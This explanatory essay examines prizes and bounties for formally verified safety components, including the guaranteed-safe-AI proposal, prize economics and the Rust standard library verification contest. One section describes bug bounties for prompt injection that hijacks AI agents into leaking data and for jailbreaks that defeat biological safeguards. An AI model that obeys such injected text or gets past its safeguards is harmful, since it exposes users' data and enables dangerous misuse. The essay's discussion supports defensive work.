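# Prizes and bounties for verified safety components, and how they can be exploited

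## What a verified component is and what a prize can pay for

A prize for a verified safety component is money that a sponsor promises to whoever delivers software or a design, together with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety requirement. The sponsor might be a government agency, a charity or a company, and the contributor might be a university group, a firm, a hobbyist or an AI system that somebody runs for the purpose. A program checks the proof, so in principle the sponsor does not need to know or trust the contributor.

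Sponsors can also pay for the safety requirement itself, or for mistakes found in it. Little has been written about such prizes for AI. Most of the practical experience comes from software verification and smart contract security. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, which gives people good reason to attack them.

### A speed limiter and its proof

Take a warehouse cart that must never go faster than 10 metres per second. Ten times a second, its controller reads the speed v and the acceleration the route planner requests, then sends command a to the motor.

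The *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the component must or must not do. Here it is short: v ≤ 10 at every step. The *implementation* is the code that runs, and one line is enough for it:

a = min(request, (10 − v) / 0.1)

The proof also needs a description of how the cart responds to a command. The simplest is that the next speed equals v + 0.1 × a. The code never sends a command above (10 − v) / 0.1, so the next speed is at most v + (10 − v), which is 10. A cart that starts at or below the limit therefore stays at or below it at every step. This argument covers every sequence of requests the planner could make, which no number of test drives could do.

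A *proof checker* is a program that reads such an argument in formal notation and accepts or rejects it. A *verifier*, as the word is used here, also searches for the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, and compare its job to confirming that a needle is a needle after someone else has searched the haystack. A *verified component* is code together with a machine-checked proof that it meets the stated specification.

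A ramp that adds 0.5 metres per second squared would push the cart past the limit to a steady 10.05 metres per second, where the controller brakes just hard enough to cancel the ramp. The proof would still be valid, because the description of the cart omits the ramp. A speed sensor that reads 0.2 metres per second too low would let the cart reach 10.2. An engineer can fix this by assuming a maximum sensor error of 0.2, lowering the target in the code to 9.8 and proving the result again, but the guarantee then depends on the sensor staying within that error. The specification may also be too loose, since a controller that never moves the cart satisfies it.

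The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the cart, it includes the checker, the tools that translate the code into machine instructions, and the descriptions of the motor, sensor and floor. Trusted bases have failed in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the underlying hardware.

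For a long time the main obstacle was that proofs took experts years to write. That is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This is a developer's account of its own product, but proving properties of compiled code does have an advantage, because the proof doesn't depend on trusting the compiler. Deciding what to prove is not getting easier at the same rate. As Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone must first write down how an application should behave, and even a verified application may behave in ways its designers did not anticipate.

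### The proposal, part by part

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise the three ingredients of the cart's guarantee into a framework they call *guaranteed safe AI*. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, as the speed equation did for the cart. A *verifier* supplies auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The evidence can be a full proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

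The suggestion to pay outsiders for these parts came a few months later in *Provably Safe AI* (2024), which summarises a discussion between Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, who both helped write the framework. Its list of useful projects for the field includes "a prize and incentive system for generating the pieces of a system". The entry also raises the question of whether one could write safety specifications for the prize itself, so that it resists exploitation by adversaries.

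The proof is the easiest part of the framework to buy. Finding one may take enormous effort, but a sponsor can check it easily and without knowing how the contributor found it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read). They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, and an ordinary formal proof is at level 9.

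Specifications are much harder to buy, because no program can confirm that a formal sentence captures what people want. Some narrow cases look feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Their most ambitious example is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in all contexts, which would be very difficult to judge. Even specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed model of the world and a settled meaning of harm. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI*, drawing on experience in cryptography, recalls that formal definitions of much simpler concepts took decades to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues also think that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria in a specification, and a sponsor cannot buy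 that from a single contributor. A sponsor could more easily pay for a concrete situation in which two candidate specifications produce different results, because the judges would only have to examine one case.

World models fall somewhere in between. A sponsor can compare a submitted model with measurements, and engineers already write good ones for aircraft controllers and other settings they control. People and economies are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model of human behaviour should allow a set of possible behaviours and that the specification should hold for each. Any prize for world models would also have to account for their calculation that, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% after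 1,000 steps, which the cart completes in 100 seconds. A prize for accuracy per step could therefore reward a model that supports only a very weak safety guarantee over a working day.

Another commenter on *Provably Safe AI*, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its social and technical surroundings. This is a deeper objection to paying for individual components. The commenter challenges readers to write a specification for a biology lab that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking valuable research. The thread also includes an offer to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would make a provably unpickable mechanical lock, one of the listed projects.

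Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But their discussion of self-driving cars shows why the objection matters for prizes. Engineers can state formally what the whole car must do even when they cannot state what its object detector must do. A sponsor would then have no specification to give a contributor who wants to build the detector. So before a sponsor can offer a prize for components, someone must divide the system's safety requirement into requirements on the parts and show that parts meeting them would together satisfy it. A verified speed limiter is useful without this work, but it does not by itself make a warehouse safe.

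### What money can buy, and in what form

A sponsor in this field could be paying for any of four things, and the procedure for accepting a submission is different for each.

| What the sponsor buys | Example with the cart | What settles whether it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | "v ≤ 10 at every step", with the assumptions about sensor and floor | Human judgement about intent, with programs to help |
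| A component proved against a given specification | The controller code and its proof | A proof checker, plus confirmation that the proof concerns the code delivered |
| A flaw in a specification or component | The ramp, and a recorded run at 10.05 | A reproducible counterexample, or an argument that the specification misses its purpose |
| A tool | A program that searches for proofs about controllers | Performance on tasks that the sponsor sets |

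Machines can check the second row most fully, and it has already been tried. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest that the foundation and AWS launched in November 2024. A proof rules out any violation of the specification under its assumptions, so anyone looking for flaws in a verified component has to look in the specification or the trusted base, which the checker cannot test.

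The form of payment is a separate choice. A *prize* is a payment promised in advance for a result, whoever delivers it. A *bounty* is a standing prize for each item of a kind, such as each flaw found or each function proved. A *grant* pays a chosen team to attempt something, and the team normally keeps the money if an honest attempt fails. A *procurement contract* commits a chosen supplier to deliver a described product for an agreed price. An *advance purchase commitment* is a promise to buy a stated quantity of a future product at a stated price, once someone makes it to the required standard. Prizes and bounties appeal to sponsors in large part because the contributor bears the cost of failure.

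Judging by its own plan, the main public programme built around the guaranteed-safe idea does not use prizes. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of ambitious research, has run Safeguarded AI since mid-2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann explains two changes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, dated May 2026. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper also seemed less likely than before, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient.

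ARIA now funds two areas, tooling and applications. Tooling covers the mathematics for modelling mixed physical and digital systems, a database in which many AI agents can store and check proofs in parallel, ways for people to write and audit specifications, and research on who should have a say in them. ARIA had committed the whole tooling budget by May. Applications begin with cybersecurity, and some of that money was still unallocated in May. Ammann argues for starting there partly by citing the seL4 microkernel, a small verified core for an operating system. It withstood sustained attack by testers in an American defence programme that included a manned helicopter. Work on tools is open-source or permissively licensed by default.

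In terms of the table, ARIA mostly buys tools, and through its applications area some verified components. It selects teams through calls for proposals, as funders do for grants and research contracts. Ammann does not say which of the two ARIA uses. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists funding under the programme as open. Two of Ammann's remarks still matter for prize design. The first is that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The second is that a party that did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question, which is why the table requires more than a checker's approval.

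### Bounties for making a model misbehave

Most of the money now offered to outsiders as AI safety bounties pays for evidence that a deployed AI model or product can be made to fail, rather than for verified components. The idea came from software companies, which have long paid people who report security holes privately. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether AI vendors should do the same for exploits specific to AI, and whether governments or charities could pay where vendors would not. By 2020 the proposal had widened to include bias and safety, with payments that would depend on the severity of the problem. Its proponents already worried that poorly specified bounties would create perverse incentives. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) records that Twitter offered bounties in July 2021 for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm.

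According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early OpenAI trial with ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 of prizes in total, paid in access to the company's models. OpenAI found few problems that its internal testers had not already noticed, but it learned which routes of attack were most common. Advocates in 2023 were also considering having an independent body define dangerous capabilities and pay anyone who showed that a model had them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* also recommended large reward programmes for breakthroughs in AI safety, such as in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). These would be closer to prizes for components, since they would pay for something that works.

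OpenAI's current programmes show how far the other branch has grown. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) invites reports of, among other things, third-party text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action. The attack must work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI runs private programmes for those. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), it raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000, for selected applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company's older bounty for ordinary security vulnerabilities had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional finding, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI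 raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

These programmes are useful, but a successful claim shows the company a failure without providing a new component to fix it. A working jailbreak establishes that at least one input defeats the safeguard, whereas the proof about the cart covers every input its assumptions allow. If a bounty goes unclaimed, the safeguard may be sound, or the reward may have been too small to attract anyone who could break it.

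## The case for paying by prize, premise by premise

The argument for buying verified components by prize has four premises. First, checking a proof takes far less work than finding it. Second, the checker confirms the property the sponsor wants. Third, the sponsor therefore doesn't need to trust the contributor, or even choose one. Fourth, the prize leads people to do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

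Economists have compared prizes with grants and patents for decades, but they had vaccines, farm machinery and spacecraft in mind, so applying their results to verified components takes some inference.

### Checking a proof costs far less than finding it

For most inventions, judging the entries is expensive. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) point out in *Intellectual Property* that a sponsor who wants each payment to match an invention's value has to assess every invention, whereas a patent system incurs that cost only when somebody goes to court. A proof checker removes most of the expense of judging. If 40 contributors each submit one entry and an expert review costs $500, the reviews cost $20,000, which could have paid for another prize. If a checker uses $1 of computing per entry, the total is $40, and the sponsor can let anybody enter as often as they like.

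The closest precedent comes from mathematics. The Wolfskehl prize promised money to the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, a survey of the economics, Williams cites it as a case where paying for whatever meets a fixed technical description is unlikely to cause problems.

A public check that is easy to run also protects contributors, because sponsors are tempted to underpay once the work is done. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) gives two historical examples. The inventor of the marine chronometer struggled to collect the British government's £20,000 prize for finding longitude at sea, though some historians sympathise with the judges. South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000 in 1802, then suspended payment, sued to get its money back and had him arrested, before a later legislature relented. If the sponsor publishes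 the specification and the checker in advance, contributors can run the same test themselves, and everyone can see when a sponsor refuses a valid proof.

Before a submission is accepted, somebody must run the checker and also confirm that the proof is about the delivered code and that the theorem is the one the sponsor asked for. Kremer worried that, under fixed rewards, General Motors could stick a useless piece of metal onto a Chevrolet and claim a reward for the invention because the car sold well. A contributor who may choose what to prove can similarly claim a prize for a true but useless theorem.

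The sponsor can prevent this by fixing the statement beforehand, but then has to pay for writing it. A specification that costs $30,000 to write and review adds $30,000 to the cost of a single component, or $300 to the cost of each of a hundred components that must all meet it. So the saving is large when many components share a requirement, and it may disappear for a one-off component.

### The property checked is the property wanted

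This premise is most likely to hold when the sponsor defines what counts as valuable, as an army does when it orders equipment, or when the goal is to prove the formal statement itself, as with Fermat's theorem. In other cases, sponsors have made mistakes in both directions.

In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Williams recounts that Whirlpool won the competition the following year on the technical specifications, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Customers bought fewer, probably because of the price, and Whirlpool never received the prize. Without the sales condition, the utilities would have paid for a refrigerator that met every requirement but few people wanted. The Rockefeller Foundation, by contrast, may have set too many requirements for the $1 million prize it offered in 1994 for a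 test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost under 25 cents and give results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training could interpret. Nobody ever claimed the money.

A gap between the specification and the goal matters even when contributors are honest, because they focus on what they are paid for. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils the answers.

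For a verified component, let the measured task be getting the proof accepted, and let the unmeasured task be care that nobody pays for, such as looking for ramps in the warehouse that the description of the cart omits. The sponsor pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured work. In the model, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the sponsor of a little more proof work, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. C₁₁ is the rate at which proof work becomes more burdensome as the contributor does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same rate for care. C₁₂ is the rate at which each becomes more burdensome as the contributor does more of the other. The contributor's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the measurement.

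If there is no noise, which is the most favourable assumption for a proof checker, the denominator becomes 1 and the best rate is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care that each extra hour of proof work displaces. Suppose an extra hour of proof work is worth $100 to the sponsor and an extra hour of care is worth $150. If the two don't compete for the contributor's time, the sponsor should pay the full $100. If an hour of proof work displaces half an hour of care, the best rate drops to $100 − $75 = $25. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$50. A contributor could avoid a negative rate by holding back a finished proof, so the sponsor does best to pay no bonus. A more accurate checker would not change this, because the loss comes from work the checker doesn't measure.

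Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. They show that a flat fee is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, when the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and the measured and unmeasured parts draw on the same supply of effort.

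They also suggest splitting the job, so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weaker ones. A sponsor could put engineers on salary to write the specification and inspect the warehouse, and let outsiders compete over the proof. The formula assumes a contributor who would take some care without being paid for it, but an anonymous entrant would never have visited the warehouse anyway, so the prize doesn't draw effort away from inspecting it. Splitting the job is a good but incomplete answer. The person writing the proof is often well placed to notice mistakes in the specification, and may keep quiet about those that make the prize easier to win unless the sponsor also rewards people for reporting them.

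A sponsor can also make part of the payment depend on later use, as the utilities did. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes have typically rewarded demonstrations rather than products fit for wide use, and they propose adding a market test. They base this on the advance market commitment for a pneumococcal vaccine, for which governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Under such a commitment, a poor country might pay $1 per treatment and the sponsors a further $15, up to a set number of treatments, so the developer earns little unless countries want the vaccine. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, similarly conclude from theory that when a buyer can't verify research effort and doesn't know what the product will cost to implement, the best scheme relies mainly on a follow-on contract,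 with a cash prize as a supplement.

For a verified component, this could mean paying some of the money when the checker accepts the proof and the rest for each installation. That would screen out controllers that never let the cart move. It would be worse at finding missing safety requirements, because the people the cart might hit aren't the ones buying it.

### The sponsor need not trust or select the contributor

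Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, argued that the choice between patents, prizes and research contracts depends on what the government and inventors know. In Williams's summary, prizes and contracts beat patents when both know a project's costs and benefits, because a patent holder's mark-up works like a heavy tax on the buyers of one product, and spreading the cost over all taxpayers does less damage. Patents can do better when inventors know more than the government and it must set its terms before learning what they know, because patents give firms a reason to drop projects of little value.

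A prize suits a sponsor who can describe the result and estimate its value, but doesn't know who can achieve it. A formal specification describes the result exactly, and the sponsor doesn't have to guess who will find the proof.

Funders need to know more about the recipient of a grant than about the winner of a prize, because they pay the grant before the work is done. A researcher could take the money and do very little. Gallini and Scotchmer say that the prospect of the next grant prevents this, since funders look at past success. That works for known researchers with a career in the field, but not for an anonymous contributor who appears once.

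Patents don't require the sponsor to choose anyone either, but they fit safety components badly. Much of the benefit goes to bystanders who buy nothing, so sales would understate the component's worth, and the patent would restrict the use of something the sponsor wants used everywhere. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, defends the market for inventions on the ground that its prices guide inventors, but here those prices would be a poor guide. Kremer's proposal would address the restriction on use by having the government buy patents. The government would hold an auction to find out what a patent is worth to a private owner, offer the inventor that amount times a fixed mark-up, and put most of the patents it bought into the public domain. It would sell a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder to give bidders a reason to bid honestly. France did something similar without an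 auction in 1839, when it bought the patent for Daguerreotype photography, and rapid improvements followed. Kremer generally assumes that an invention is worth twice as much to society as to its owner. For a component that mainly protects bystanders, the right multiple could be far higher, and the auction would not reveal it.

Not selecting who does the work has real drawbacks. In *Push or Pull?*, Rietzke (2015) models a researcher whose chance of success depends on ability, on visible investment such as equipment, and on effort that the funder can't see. If only the effort is hidden, a prize is generally best. If only the ability is hidden, a grant alone is best, because a prize generous enough to attract a weaker researcher overpays a stronger one. When both are hidden, the best scheme can be a grant or a mixture of the two. Gallini and Scotchmer add that an open prize won't necessarily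 attract the contributor with the lowest costs, whom a sponsor might have found by negotiating.

These objections are about money. Overpaying a contributor doesn't make the proof less valid, and a sponsor in a hurry may think the premium worth paying. A more serious problem is that a proof justifies trust only in the property it covers. A hostile contributor could submit a controller that respects the speed limit but also sends the warehouse's floor plan to a competitor. The sponsor can cut the component off from the network, or extend the specification to forbid everything except sending commands to the motor. These precautions are easy when the component is one line of code, but if a large component needs network access to do its job, the sponsor may well want to know who wrote it.

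### The money draws work that nobody would otherwise have done

The best historical evidence that Williams reports comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held contests for farm technology between 1839 and 1939. In total, 15,032 inventions competed for 1,986 awards. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas compared the contests with British patent records and found that inventors patented more in the fields the society had targeted. Doubling the prize money was associated with a 4% increase in the better patents, those whose owners paid to renew them, and each additional medal with a 20 to 21% increase. The contests therefore probably caused extra invention, though the honour of winning a medal seems to have mattered more than the prize money.

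A randomised experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani is more relevant to software. More than 500 skilled programmers worked for ten days on an algorithm for NASA, with some groups competing for $1,000 and others for a non-cash prize. The cash prize nearly doubled performance, and its effect was larger for more skilled programmers. This supports the premise for short programming tasks with a clear score, but proving properties of a large system may take much longer.

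Most prizes have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell what they caused. Nearly all of the about 200 prizes on a list compiled by the consultancy McKinsey had a winner, but some winners would have done the work anyway. Williams points out that several firms were already investing in faster genome sequencing when the $10 million Archon X Prize for it appeared. The vaccine commitment opened in June 2009 and had offers from four suppliers by October, far too soon for anyone to have developed a vaccine from scratch. *Prizes vs Patents*, an advocate's review of this literature, quotes the economists who studied the commitment as admitting they don't know whether or when the vaccines would have arrived without it.

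Getting a result sooner can still be worth paying for, especially in safety, where a component may be needed before a system goes into use. A sponsor of proofs could also get better evidence than most sponsors about whether its bounties have an effect. It could take a list of 200 functions that need proofs, offer bounties on 100 chosen at random, and compare how many in each half have proofs a year later. Some contributors might move from the unpaid functions to the paid ones, so the sponsor would also have to check whether work on the unpaid half slowed down.

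Even when prize money draws extra work, much of that work may be duplicated. Suppose a winner-take-all prize pays $20,000 for one proof. Each attempt costs $4,000 and would succeed, and each entrant is equally likely to finish first.

| Entrants | Each one's chance of winning | Average profit per entrant | Total spent by entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | 50% | $6,000 | $8,000 |
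| 3 | 33% | $2,667 | $12,000 |
| 4 | 25% | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | 20% | $0 | $20,000 |
| 6 | 17% | −$667 | $24,000 |

Entering is worthwhile on average until there are five contributors. Together they then spend $20,000, as much as the prize is worth, on one accepted result, when a single attempt would have cost $4,000. Doubling the prize would draw ten entrants, who would spend $40,000 on the same proof. If AI systems cut the cost of an attempt to $400, the original prize would have room for fifty entrants, who would again spend $20,000 in total. The sponsor could have offered $4,000 and attracted one entrant, but only if it had known the cost of an attempt in advance, and it chose a prize partly because it didn't.

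Duplication looks better when attempts can fail. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, four contributors enter, since a fifth would expect to win $3,875 after spending $4,000. The four have about a 94% chance of producing at least one proof, compared with 50% for a single attempt. But the fourth entrant adds only 6.25 percentage points for $4,000, or $64,000 per additional success. The extra attempt makes sense for a component that separates a dangerous system from its surroundings, but probably not for a routine one.

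Patents also lead to wasteful duplication, which Kremer roughly guesses takes up a quarter of research spending under the patent system. Williams notes that prizes may make the problem worse by discouraging people from sharing partial results. In software verification, a second proof of the same theorem about the same code is worth almost nothing, whereas a second vaccine may work better than the first.

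Entrants also have to be able to afford to lose. With five entrants, each has an 80% chance of losing $4,000, and the standard deviation of an entrant's profit is $8,000. A firm that enters 25 unrelated contests of this kind reduces the standard deviation of its average profit per contest to $1,600. A doctoral student who enters only one can't spread the risk this way, and Williams cites the argument that academics may be able to pursue prizes only when other funding already supports the work. If cautious people stay away and only three contributors enter, there is less duplication, and the average profit of $2,667 is in effect their pay for bearing the risk. So even a prize that is open to anyone will tend to attract firms with reserves and people who would enjoy the problem anyway.

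Paying several entrants spreads the risk. For the same $20,000, the sponsor could pay $4,000 to each of five contributors who deliver an accepted result, and nobody who delivered would lose money. Paying all five makes sense if they design different controllers, because one may brake more smoothly than another. If they all prove the same theorem about the same code, the sponsor pays five times for the same result. The sponsor would do better to divide the work into separate functions and offer a bounty on each.

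Paying by stages reduces the risk and the waste. Suppose the first $1,000 of each attempt goes on an intermediate result. The sponsor pays five contributors $1,000 each for that result, then lets two of them compete for a final prize of $6,000, with $3,000 of work left for each. The two finalists break even on average, nobody can lose more than $3,000, and the contributors' total spending and the sponsor's bill each fall from $20,000 to $11,000. But the sponsor has to specify the intermediate result and decide who goes through, which brings back some of the judgement that the prize was meant to avoid. If neither finalist succeeds, the sponsor loses the $5,000 it paid for the first stage, as it would with a grant.

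## Paying for proofs against a fixed specification

Since November 2024, AWS (Amazon's cloud computing business) and the Rust Foundation have run a contest to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust. It provides the fullest record of payments for proofs against a fixed specification. The organizers split the work into challenges and set a cash reward for each.

Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, for instance by reading data the program has already discarded. Some low-level code needs operations the compiler can't check, so programmers mark that code as unsafe and take responsibility for it. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues count about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library and a further 3,000 that use unsafe code internally. A mistake in any of them can cause *undefined behaviour*, where the language no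 longer guarantees anything about what the program will do. Over three years, developers reported more than 74 bugs that broke Rust's safety guarantees.

The specification for every function is much the same, that it must have no undefined behaviour. Le Blanc and Lam (2025), in *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)*, explain that the contest concentrates on this because Rust has an exhaustive list of what counts as undefined behaviour, while nobody has settled what it would mean for each function to be fully correct. The organisers therefore avoided most of the work of writing a separate specification for each component. Some of that work remains, because many functions are safe only if the caller meets certain conditions, and somebody has to write those conditions down.

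### How a challenge works

One challenge offers $10,000 for verifying the code that handles tree nodes in BTreeMap, which keeps its entries sorted in a tree.

Anyone may propose a challenge, using a form in the contest's handbook, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*. The proposer names the target, explains why it matters, and lists the assumptions a contributor may make, such as a particular theory of when two pointers may refer to the same memory. Rust has no official formal definition, and Cook and colleagues warn that a later decision about the language could invalidate proofs that are sound under today's assumptions. For the success criteria, the proposer can name every function that needs a proof or require a minimum number from a list, and also specifies which kinds of undefined behaviour the proofs must rule out. A committee sets the reward.

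Most contributors use Kani, a tool that AWS maintains. They write a *proof harness*, which looks like a test but covers every possible input instead of a few chosen ones. The handbook's example is a function that subtracts the smaller of two whole numbers from the larger. Kani rejects it because the numbers can be no larger than 2,147,483,647, and subtracting −1 from that maximum gives a result that doesn't fit. Testing a dozen ordinary pairs would not reveal the problem.

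The contributor can handle this by adding a *contract*, a formal statement of what the caller must guarantee and what the function guarantees in return. Here the contract could require that the difference fit within the limit, but the proof would also pass if the contract required both numbers to be 5. The organisers therefore don't pay just because the checker accepts a proof.

To claim the BTreeMap reward, a contributor copies the public repository, adds contracts and harnesses without changing the library's runtime behaviour, and submits the changes. The repository automatically runs the approved tools on all the proofs, old and new. If they pass, at least two committee members compare the contracts with the documented safety conditions and look for any that exclude too many inputs. Reviewers take submissions in the order they arrive, so contributors compete to submit first, but each challenge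 has a public discussion page where they can check whether others are already working on it. Once the reviewers approve a solution, the organisers merge it and the reward is due.

Rust's developers release a new version of the library every six weeks. The organisers periodically update their copy and rerun the proofs to check whether a change has broken any of them. A proof about last year's code is of little use to a sponsor if everyone has since installed a newer version.

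### Who collected the rewards

In October 2025, Le Blanc and Lam listed 27 challenges, nine of which had accepted solutions. The rewards ranged from $5,000 to $25,000, depending on how hard the committee expected each challenge to be. Four of the solved challenges had listed rewards, which totaled $45,000, and the other five had none listed yet. The 18 open challenges offered a total of $220,000. Nobody had made a serious attempt at BTreeMap, or at either of the two $25,000 challenges, which cover functions for searching text.

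An unclaimed reward costs the sponsor little, but it leaves the code unverified. In 2026, Cook and colleagues still listed BTreeMap's internals among the parts that the proofs covered only partially or not at all. A lack of suitable tools doesn't obviously explain this, since Le Blanc and Lam thought any of the approved ones might work. The $10,000 reward may be too small for the specialist time the job needs.

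Most of the people who solved challenges were already close to the field. Twelve came from Carnegie Mellon University, in three teams of four, and all three teams solved challenges with no listed reward amount. Bart Jacobs of KU Leuven solved two with VeriFast, a verification tool he helped create. Le Blanc and Lam solved one themselves, and three people from Cryspen, a verification company, solved another. Only three solvers had no known affiliation. The open rules let in a few people whom a sponsor might never have found, but the contest mostly drew people who had other reasons to do the work.

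The published accounts give different figures for participation, but the figures are probably compatible. Cook and colleagues report more than 450 pull requests (proposed changes to the repository) and at least 21 external contributors from four institutions, while Le Blanc and Lam mention interest from researchers at six universities. Le Blanc and Lam's list of accepted solutions names 21 different people, whose known affiliations are Carnegie Mellon, KU Leuven, the University of Waterloo and Cryspen. So the 21 contributors are probably the people behind accepted solutions, and the six universities probably include groups that took an interest without solving a challenge, for example by contributing a tool. Amazon's own staff were heavily involved, and the pull request total probably includes their work, since 21 outsiders are unlikely to have submitted more than 21 each.

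### Hand-written proofs and Autoharness

In the first fifteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with contracts, and more than 50 proofs in VeriFast. The number of new contracts levelled off around October 2025. At that point, Le Blanc and Lam found contracts on only 361 (about 4%) of the 9,078 functions in the library's core that are unsafe or use unsafe code internally. The whole library has 33,955 functions, and the Rust Foundation acknowledges that people writing proofs by hand were never going to cover tens of thousands of them.

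AWS's Kani team responded by building Autoharness, which writes the harnesses automatically. For each function in the library, it checks whether it can generate arbitrary values for all the inputs. If so, it writes a harness that calls the function on those values, and Kani looks for undefined behaviour. Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they accept inputs of any type and it couldn't choose which type to use. It produced harnesses for the other 16,748. Kani verified 11,970 of these, and the rest failed because of timeouts, unsupported features or missing descriptions of lower-level operations.

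That is a great many more than 725, but Cook and colleagues are careful to point out that the results differ in strength:

| Functions verified through Autoharness | With a contract | Without a contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe functions | 184 | 622 | 806 |
| Safe functions that use unsafe code internally | 44 | 926 | 970 |
| Other safe functions | 67 | 10,127 | 10,194 |
| All | 295 | 11,675 | 11,970 |

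Adding the 694 hand-written harnesses with contracts to the 295 in the table gives 989 functions proved against a contract, about 3% of the library. Cook and colleagues consider these the campaign's strongest results.

The 622 unsafe functions without contracts are the hardest to interpret. Kani found no undefined behaviour in them on any input, even though their programmers had marked them as unsafe. There may have been little to prove. Le Blanc and Lam found that, in one challenge, 67% of the functions that directly called a particular unsafe operation were trivially safe. Alternatively, the danger may be of a kind Kani doesn't check, such as two parts of a program changing the same memory at once. Someone has to examine each function, by hand or with another tool, to tell which explanation applies.

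If the organisers had offered $20 for each verified function instead of a reward for each challenge, whoever ran Autoharness could have claimed $239,400. Of this, $203,880 would have been for ordinary safe functions, where the compiler already prevents most of the errors in question. The 622 ambiguous results would have earned $12,440, and the 295 functions with contracts would have earned only $5,900.

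At a flat rate of $20 per function, Jacobs's proof for linked lists would have earned $480, because it verifies 19 functions directly and implies that five more are safe. The contest listed $5,000 for it. Unlike a typical Autoharness result, the proof shows that the functions are safe for lists of any length, and it required a detailed formal description of how the list owns its memory. A flat rate would have drawn contributors towards work that a tool could do in bulk, which is also the work the sponsor could most easily have done itself.

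Kani follows calls from ordinary safe functions into any unsafe code they reach, so Cook and colleagues have good reason to count these functions. But $20 is far too little for a linked-list function and probably too much for running a program on one more simple function. Paying extra for contracts wouldn't solve the problem, because a contributor could write hundreds of them for trivially safe functions. The organisers avoided this by choosing the functions in each challenge themselves and having people read the contracts.

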